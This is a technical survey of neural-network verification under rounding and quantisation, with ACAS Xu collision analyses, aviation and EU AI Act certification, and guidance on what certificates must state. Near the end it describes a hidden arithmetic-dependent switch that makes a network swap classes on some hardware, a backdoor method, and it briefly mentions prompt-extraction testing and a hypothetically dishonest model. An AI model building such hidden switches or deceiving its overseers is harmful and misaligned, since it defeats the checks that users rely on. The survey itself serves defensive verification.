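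*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proves the PSPACE-hardness by translating logical formulas in which "for every" and "there is" alternate over true-or-false variables. A variable that depends on k others has a truth table with 2^k entries. The proof stores the whole table in the bits of one number, which has about a million bits when k = 20.

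Henzinger and colleagues concluded that quantisation itself causes the extra difficulty, because satisfying a bit-level formula alone is only an NP problem. Their hardness result gives only a lower bound, and only for bit-level conditions, but Alsmann and colleagues report that it is widely misread as showing that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-complete. With linear conditions, the problem remains NP-complete after quantisation, so Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the richer specification language.

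The paper's table shows that verifying bit-level conditions on an already quantised network is still NP-complete. The problem becomes PSPACE-hard only when the instance combines these conditions with a separately stated bit width, which can be enormous. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a network stored in 8 or 32 bits.

To prove the upper bound for fixed-point formats, Alsmann and colleagues use automata that read numbers one bit at a time and store only the carries, like the automata for real addition. Floating-point addition must first align numbers with different exponents. If the exponents can be very far apart, the automaton may have to store too many bits, so the exact complexity for floating-point formats is still open.

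Alsmann and colleagues infer that sound tools for quantised networks need no asymptotic overhead compared with tools for real arithmetic. But two NP-complete problems can differ greatly in how hard they are to solve in practice. Over the real numbers, a ReLU unit has two linear pieces, and tools that use linear programming rely on this. Henzinger and colleagues point out that in k-bit fixed-point arithmetic the same unit becomes a staircase whose number of steps grows exponentially with k, up to 256 for 8 bits. Their improved encodings made verification of quantised networks up to three orders of magnitude faster than existing methods, which handled only much smaller networks than the tools for real arithmetic did.

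### Outward rounding

PyRAT rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up to guard against rounding errors in its own calculations. Lemesle and colleagues state that this outward rounding makes PyRAT sound with respect to real arithmetic. The guarantee therefore covers the network as computed in real arithmetic. It extends to the floating-point program that runs the network only under the conditions that Szász and colleagues give, in particular that PyRAT and the program add numbers in the same order.

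Outward rounding is also slow, because the processor has to keep switching between rounding modes. PyRAT's users can turn it off, and it isn't available on graphics processors because the library PyRAT uses there doesn't let a program choose the rounding mode. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, tested both modes of PyRAT on nine queries from SAT-ReLU, a VNN-COMP 2025 benchmark with known answers. With five minutes per query, the sound mode settled one, and the graphics-processor mode settled three but got two of them wrong.

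Tsao and Talbot's tool, JET, uses outward rounding on graphics processors. It answered two of the nine queries correctly and ran out of time on the rest. Nine queries are too few to rank tools, especially as Tsao and Talbot had switched off the searches for counterexamples that most tools run first. But the test shows that the verifier's arithmetic can produce a wrong answer even before the network is deployed. JET's guarantee, like PyRAT's, applies to the formula and involves no assumption about the order in which a deployed program adds numbers.

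### Lipschitz certificates with an allowance for rounding

Murray adapts the Lipschitz rule to the program. The rule certifies an input x at radius r if the winning margin exceeds L·r, where L bounds how fast that margin can change. A program has no such bound, because rounding can make its output jump between two nearly equal inputs. Murray therefore keeps the formula's L and adds two allowances for rounding. Let m be the margin that the program computes at x.

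1. The formula's margin at x is at least m − E₁, where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at x.
2. At any other input within distance r, the formula's margin is at least m − E₁ − L·r.
3. The program's margin at that input is at least m − E₁ − L·r − E₂, where E₂ bounds the effect of rounding anywhere within that distance.

If the margin is still positive for every competing class after subtracting the rounding allowances, the program assigns every representable input in the ball the same class as x. For example, if m = 1, L = 2 and r = 0.4, the original rule leaves a margin of 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Subtracting rounding allowances that total 0.002 leaves 0.198, so the certificate still holds.

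To find E₁ and E₂, Murray starts from a textbook bound. If a program adds n products, each operation has a relative error of at most u, and no result is so small that it loses extra digits, then the total error is at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) · (the sum of the products' absolute values).

In 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2^-24, so for 1,000 products the error is at most 0.006% of that sum. The certifier then tracks the errors through the network. Each layer magnifies the errors it receives by at most its largest stretching factor and adds new ones. The certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

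The textbook bound holds for every order of addition, so the verifier doesn't have to find the worst one. For 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, it allows an error of about 6, which covers the difference between 0 and 1. Murray assumes that the processor rounds each operation separately and to the nearest stored number. The theory doesn't cover operations that a chip fuses into one step, special-purpose kernels, or activations such as sigmoid, whose computation involves rounding. Murray checked the theorems in Rocq, a program for verifying proofs, but only for one fixed order, so users have to rely on the textbook proof for other orders.

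The allowance costs little on most of Murray's test networks, which all run in 32-bit arithmetic:

| Data | Radius | Certified, assuming real arithmetic | Certified for the program | The same, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
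| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 0.3 | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

The last column uses an extra run in 64-bit arithmetic. Comparing the two runs at x gives the actual rounding error there, and the size of the values in each layer gives tighter bounds for nearby inputs. The certifier takes at most 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a calculation for each network that takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

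CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are large compared with the certified radius. The worst-case rounding error grows with the size of the input, whereas L·r depends only on the radius. The network for 62 EMNIST classes has the same architecture and loses only about one percentage point.

Allowing for rounding error does not reduce the number of inputs the method certifies in 64-bit arithmetic, but the method certifies none in 16-bit arithmetic. This is because the worst-case 16-bit error of a unit with 3,072 inputs can exceed the sum of the absolute values it adds, which makes the bound useless.

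Murray also tested GPUPoly, a verifier that propagates linear bounds and adds a rounding allowance at every product. These allowances build up through the layers. In its 32-bit configuration, GPUPoly verified 90% of the MNIST images but at most 0.02% of those in each of the other four image data sets. Murray calls GPUPoly's method sound for floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues show that DeepPoly, on which it is based, can miss outputs if the program adds numbers in a different order from the verifier.

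Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate in the tests. But it is an unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines, so users have to trust that it implements the proven theorems correctly.

### Mixed-integer encodings

A mixed-integer linear program is a system of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0-or-1 variable records whether a ReLU unit is inactive or active, so a solver can search over activation patterns. To model the network's floating-point execution instead of its real-number formula, an encoding can let each computed value lie anywhere in a small interval around the exact result. Murray reports that FMIPVerify takes this approach, but that its developers tested it only on images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels and on networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

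An encoding with a separate interval for every addition covers only one order of summation. An encoding could cover all orders by using the textbook bound to give each complete sum a single, wider interval, but it would prove fewer properties.

The solver needs checking too, since it normally computes in floating-point arithmetic. Tsao and Talbot gave Gurobi, a commercial solver, a system of equations with sines and cosines. Three of the six values it returned were about 10^-14 outside the interval that a rigorous solver had computed for the closest solution. An error this small is harmless in most engineering calculations, but it can change the answer when a property holds with no margin.

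### Verifying the C program

Another approach is to verify the code that will run. Software verifiers already analyse C programs at the level of individual bits, including their floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues assembled 912 test programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew most of the correct answers from how they had built the programs or from trying every input, but for 125 of the safe programs they had to rely on tools that assume real arithmetic.

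Eight software verifiers each had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, a verifier answered correctly on 11% of the programs, answered incorrectly on 3%, and reached no conclusion on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also wrongly reported 121 safe programs as unsafe. PeSCo declared ten unsafe programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Its 2025 version solved 231 programs but made ten errors, while its 2026 version solved only 114 and made none.

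Size was the main obstacle. The average verifier solved 42% of the programs that contained a single layer, but only 3% of those with networks trained for control tasks such as docking a spacecraft. No verifier solved any of the 35 programs with networks that predict how a physical system will evolve. Such networks have at most a few hundred units, far fewer than many of the networks that VNN-COMP tools handle.

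Sigmoid and tanh raise a further difficulty because programs compute them with a mathematical library, and different libraries can return slightly different values. Manino and colleagues included the library's source code in each program. With one library, this removed almost all the wrong answers that CBMC and Pinaka had given on programs with such functions, and barely changed the number of correct answers. But most of the answers CPAChecker and PeSCo then gave were wrong.

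Unlike ONNX, the usual format for exchanging networks, C code fixes the order of operations. A proof about the C program therefore applies to a chip that executes the operations as written, as a simple microcontroller can. It doesn't apply if the compiler may reorder additions, or if the same network runs from its ONNX file on a graphics processor.

### Whole-number arithmetic

Fixed-point networks can avoid rounding errors that depend on the order of addition. In the version that Henzinger and colleagues describe, each unit adds whole-number products, then rounds the total once and limits it to a set range. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the sums fit in the available bits, so every order gives the same result. With 8-bit weights and inputs, for example, a sum of 3,072 products is at most about 100 million in absolute value, which fits in 32 bits. The order would matter again on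 a chip that limits partial sums to a smaller range.

Rounding a network to 8 bits changes its outputs much more than running it in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic does. Henzinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which properties of floating-point networks, including some found in practice, failed after quantisation. A developer who deploys the 8-bit version therefore has to verify that version, but can do so without knowing the order in which the chip adds numbers.

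## What a certificate for a deployed model can claim

A certificate can state that one stored network, run on one kind of hardware, has one formally defined property on one set of inputs. Users usually want broader answers, such as whether an aircraft will avoid a collision or whether a model is safe to release. Those answers also require evidence about sensors, physics and human behaviour, about which a verifier can only make assumptions. The most studied example is a set of networks for avoiding midair collisions.

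### Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu issues turn advisories to an unmanned aircraft, the ownship, when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. The original design looks up advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers compressed the table into 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds as input. It computes a score for each of five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Four of the advisories are weak or strong turns to either side, and the fifth is "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network runs.

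Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties, for approaching and departing intruders) | Both proved for all 42 networks tested |
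| The advice is the expected one throughout a given region (four properties, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left) | Each proved for one network |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Ran out of time |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False |

The two kinds of failure had different causes. The 35 networks in the second row tend to repeat their previous advisory, and the researchers later accepted this behaviour, so the property was wrong. The counterexample in the last row showed that a network really differed from the original table, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining.

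Even the proved properties establish little about collisions. The property for an approaching intruder covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The two aircraft close at at least about 1,940 feet per second and meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the ownship sideways by only about 22 feet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises, which counts as a near mid-air collision. The property is a useful check, since a network that advised "clear of conflict" here would be badly wrong, but the proof does not show that the advice prevents a collision.

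The proofs also assumed correct sensor readings and covered one run of one network at a time. Katz and colleagues' tool used 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. It measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues say these checks do not guarantee soundness.

### From advisories to collisions

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole control loop, in which the networks issue a new advisory every second and the aircraft responds. They added a layer that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before a network runs. The networks then have finitely many possible inputs, so a program can find their advice for each one by running them. In effect, the layer turns the networks back into a lookup table, though one that takes little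 memory.

The program works backwards from the near collisions. It divides them into small sets (1,267,200 on the coarsest grid) and computes for each set where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It runs the networks on the grid points in that region, discards those where the advice would have been different, and repeats these steps. If no earlier positions remain, the set is unreachable. If the program gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found an encounter that ends in a near collision.

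Bak and Tran tested the system under conditions that favored it, assuming perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an ownship that follows every advisory exactly and at once. The program still found near collisions in less than a minute, and these also occurred when they replayed them without the rounding layer. In one, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

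Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. But that range starts at about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises. They found a near collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

Another gap in the proof is that it checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each cross a zone 1,000 feet wide in 0.42 seconds, so they can enter and leave it between two checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

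Simplified assumptions weaken a proof more than they weaken a counterexample. A proof that assumes intruder aircraft fly straight does not cover an intruder that turns. A near collision found under the same assumption is still a real defect, because an intruder may well fly straight.

Random simulation can find such defects too, but it misses rare ones. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a near collision. The ownship never flew faster than 452 feet per second in these cases, whereas the backward search found a near collision at 882 feet per second.

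### What aviation regulators ask for

A regulator would need to know more than the properties of the network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets safety rules for aircraft in the EU. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what a system is for, what its operating limits are, how they chose the data, what the human operator does, and how they will detect declining performance after deployment.

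Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that ordinary software certification does not fit neural networks well. Engineers normally measure how much of a program their tests run, but every input to a network passes through all its units, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

EASA's alternative is learning assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in training and for showing that the network performs well on new data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and none in components at the two highest levels of criticality. A change to the hardware or software that runs the network requires a new impact analysis, because the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. The US regulator,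 the Federal Aviation Administration, prefers to learn from individual projects. One early project is a small network by Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore the recommendation.

Formal verification may supply part of the evidence. EASA and Collins Aerospace tried it on a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. They concluded that it can help establish robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to handle larger networks. ISO/IEC (2023) published a standard on using formal methods, including solvers and reachability analysis, to assess the robustness of neural networks. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools or methods developers should use for EASA's objectives.

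Much of the rulebook is still in draft. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, and took comments until August. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, which have worked together since 2019, are writing a joint standard, ED-324 or ARP6983, for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. In August 2025, they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE later gave a target of 31 December 2026.

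### The EU AI Act and the limits of digital hardware

General laws on AI also require assurances. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* that digital hardware may be unable to meet some of these requirements, including transparency and a right to explanation. They reason that meeting them requires a trustworthy system, which they define as one for which an algorithm can guarantee correct results. When two classes meet at a boundary, no algorithm can compute the correct label for every real-valued input, so they conclude that such a guarantee is sometimes impossible.

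The argument is weakest where it moves from transparency to correctness, because a decision can be wrong and still be easy to trace. In their paper on algorithm design, Boche and colleagues define the right to explanation as a right to know all the relevant factors behind a decision, and treat transparency as a condition for it. Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application. The bank can store the application, the weights and every intermediate number, and anyone who uses the same arithmetic in the same order can reproduce the result. A million multiplications would not help the applicant much, but for a ReLU network, a complete verifier could also compute how much more income the applicant would have needed to be approved. Neither reproducing the decision nor computing that income requires an algorithm that correctly predicts which applicants will repay.

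Boche, Fojtik and colleagues call their own notion of trustworthiness rather strict and say that others are easier to put into practice. They also show that the obstacle depends on how the problem is described, and that it disappears for a bounded set of quantised inputs. In the paper on algorithm design, Boche and colleagues add that human reasoning would probably fail the same standard. They can imagine self-driving cars being accepted because of better accident statistics, without any such guarantee, although they expect disputes over liability.

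The Act requires less than a guarantee of correctness. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. None of these articles requires the right label at every point of a continuum, so the theorem does not make them impossible to satisfy. The theorem would matter if a law or contract required a classifier to be correct on every real-valued input, or to flag exactly those inputs on which it is wrong.

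A verifier alone cannot establish that a model satisfies Article 15, because the article's term "appropriate" is not a formal property. A tool can prove that a classifier is robust on 66% of its test images, but a person has to judge whether 66% is appropriate for the intended use.

Under the text adopted in 2024, these duties apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A certificate that refers to Article 15 should therefore name the version of the law it relies on. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including large language models, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026.

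The Act applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA wrote its proposed specifications in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

### Proofs about a model of the world

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others set out Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that combines a formal specification, a world model and a verifier. It would provide much stronger assurances about advanced AI systems than these laws require.

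The ACAS Xu results support part of the case for this approach. The backward search found dangerous encounters that 150 million simulations had missed, and it could rule them out for a restricted range of speeds. A small checker can confirm a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found it. Writing a proof also requires stating its assumptions, so that others can challenge them.

A proof covers only the world model, and the real world may behave differently. Bak and Tran's study has all three parts of the programme on a small scale. The specification is a separation of 500 feet, the world model is a set of equations for two aircraft, and the verifier is the backward search. The proof for fast aircraft does not cover cases where a sensor misreads the distance or the intruder turns.

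One remedy is to include more possibilities in the model, such as every turn the intruder could make. A proof would then cover all of them, but the system may not be safe in every case. Bak and Tran point out that a faster intruder that manoeuvres with hostile intent can always make it unsafe. Someone therefore has to decide which manoeuvres to include, and only data about real flights can justify that choice. A monitor could also compare the intruder's actual path with the model and raise an alarm when they differ, but by then the ownship may be too close to escape.

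Testing in a simulator has the same weakness, because a simulator is also a model of the world. Engineers can at least improve a model of an aircraft by measuring how real aircraft move. For an AI system that advises millions of people, the model would have to predict what they do with the advice, and nobody has equations for that. The programme therefore looks most promising for systems with a narrow task and well-understood physics.

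### What AI developers claimed in 2026

Leading AI companies gave two quite different kinds of assurance in 2026. OpenAI introduced safety cases, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) as evidence-based safety arguments. Such an argument may combine test results, monitoring and limits on what a model can access, none of which has to be a mathematical proof.

A safety case can address questions that no verifier can handle, such as whether staff will respond to an alarm in time. But uncertainty builds up across its steps. If an argument needs ten claims to be true and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 10%. Proving one of these claims lowers that chance by at most one percentage point. A proof is still worthwhile if it replaces the most doubtful claim in the argument.

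In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that the language model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This claim specifies which programs it covers, what formal property they have and how large the inputs can be.

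The proofs are about the libraries, not Claude. A separate program checks them, so they would be just as valid if Claude were dishonest. They are good evidence that AI can reduce the work of verifying ordinary software, but they are no evidence that anyone can verify the behaviour of a language model.

### What a certificate has to name

A certificate for a network needs at least the following items. If one is missing, the claim can be true as written and still mislead the user.

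| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact weights, identified by a cryptographic hash of the file | The developer retrains or compresses the network, and the proof concerns the old version |
| Property, as a formula | Readers take "robust" or "safe" to mean more than the tool checked |
| Input set | Readers assume that the claim covers every input the system may receive |
| Arithmetic, order of operations, software libraries and hardware | The program gives a different output from the formula |
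| Tolerance | A result that holds only approximately looks exact, or a tiny error breaks a bound with no margin |
| Tool, version and trusted parts | A bug in the verifier or its solver produces a false proof |
| Assumptions about sensors, people and surroundings | The network behaves as proved, but the whole system fails |
| Changes that void the certificate | The claim outlives the conditions under which it was true |

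Rounding rarely changes the result for ordinary networks, but Szász and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit it. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the environment they run in. For instance, a unit can compute 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, whose result depends on the number format, and later layers can use that result as a switch. The network may then classify normally on one system and swap its two classes on another. The switch needs no special input, so searching for trigger inputs will not reveal it. A user who did not train the network therefore has more reason to insist that the certificate cover the arithmetic than one who did.

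If a tool produces checkable proofs, fewer parts have to be trusted. For a statistical certificate, the tolerance should include the probability that the certificate is false. If the network's inputs come from a sensor, the input set should allow for measurement error.

### One claim in this form

Suppose a manufacturer relied on Bak and Tran's proof to advertise that "ACAS Xu is verified safe for fast aircraft". A defensible version would be much longer:

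A certificate can cover the 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks, identified by their file hashes, behind a layer that rounds positions to 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. It can claim that if the aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart, they are never less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation at any of the system's once-a-second updates. The analysis gives no safety margin beyond the 500 feet. The claim assumes that the sensors make no errors, that the ownship flies at a constant speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and follows every advisory exactly and at once, and that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed of at most 1,200 feet per second. The evidence is one run of Bak and Tran's published program, so the result depends on that program, its numerical calculations and the server that ran the networks. The program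 does not produce a proof for a separate checker. The claim lapses if anyone changes the weights or the rounding layer, and it extends to another computer only if that computer gives the same advice for every rounded input.

The last condition is practical to check because the rounding layer leaves finitely many inputs to compare. A buyer can also tell from the longer version, but not from the advertisement, that the claim does not cover slower aircraft, turning intruders or the moments between updates.

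Claims about language models are even narrower in this form. If a developer tries all 4,096 prompts in a set, as Feng and Stiller did, and none reveals a secret, the developer can certify that result for those prompts, weights, software and hardware. Nobody yet knows what to write under "Property" to certify that a model is honest.
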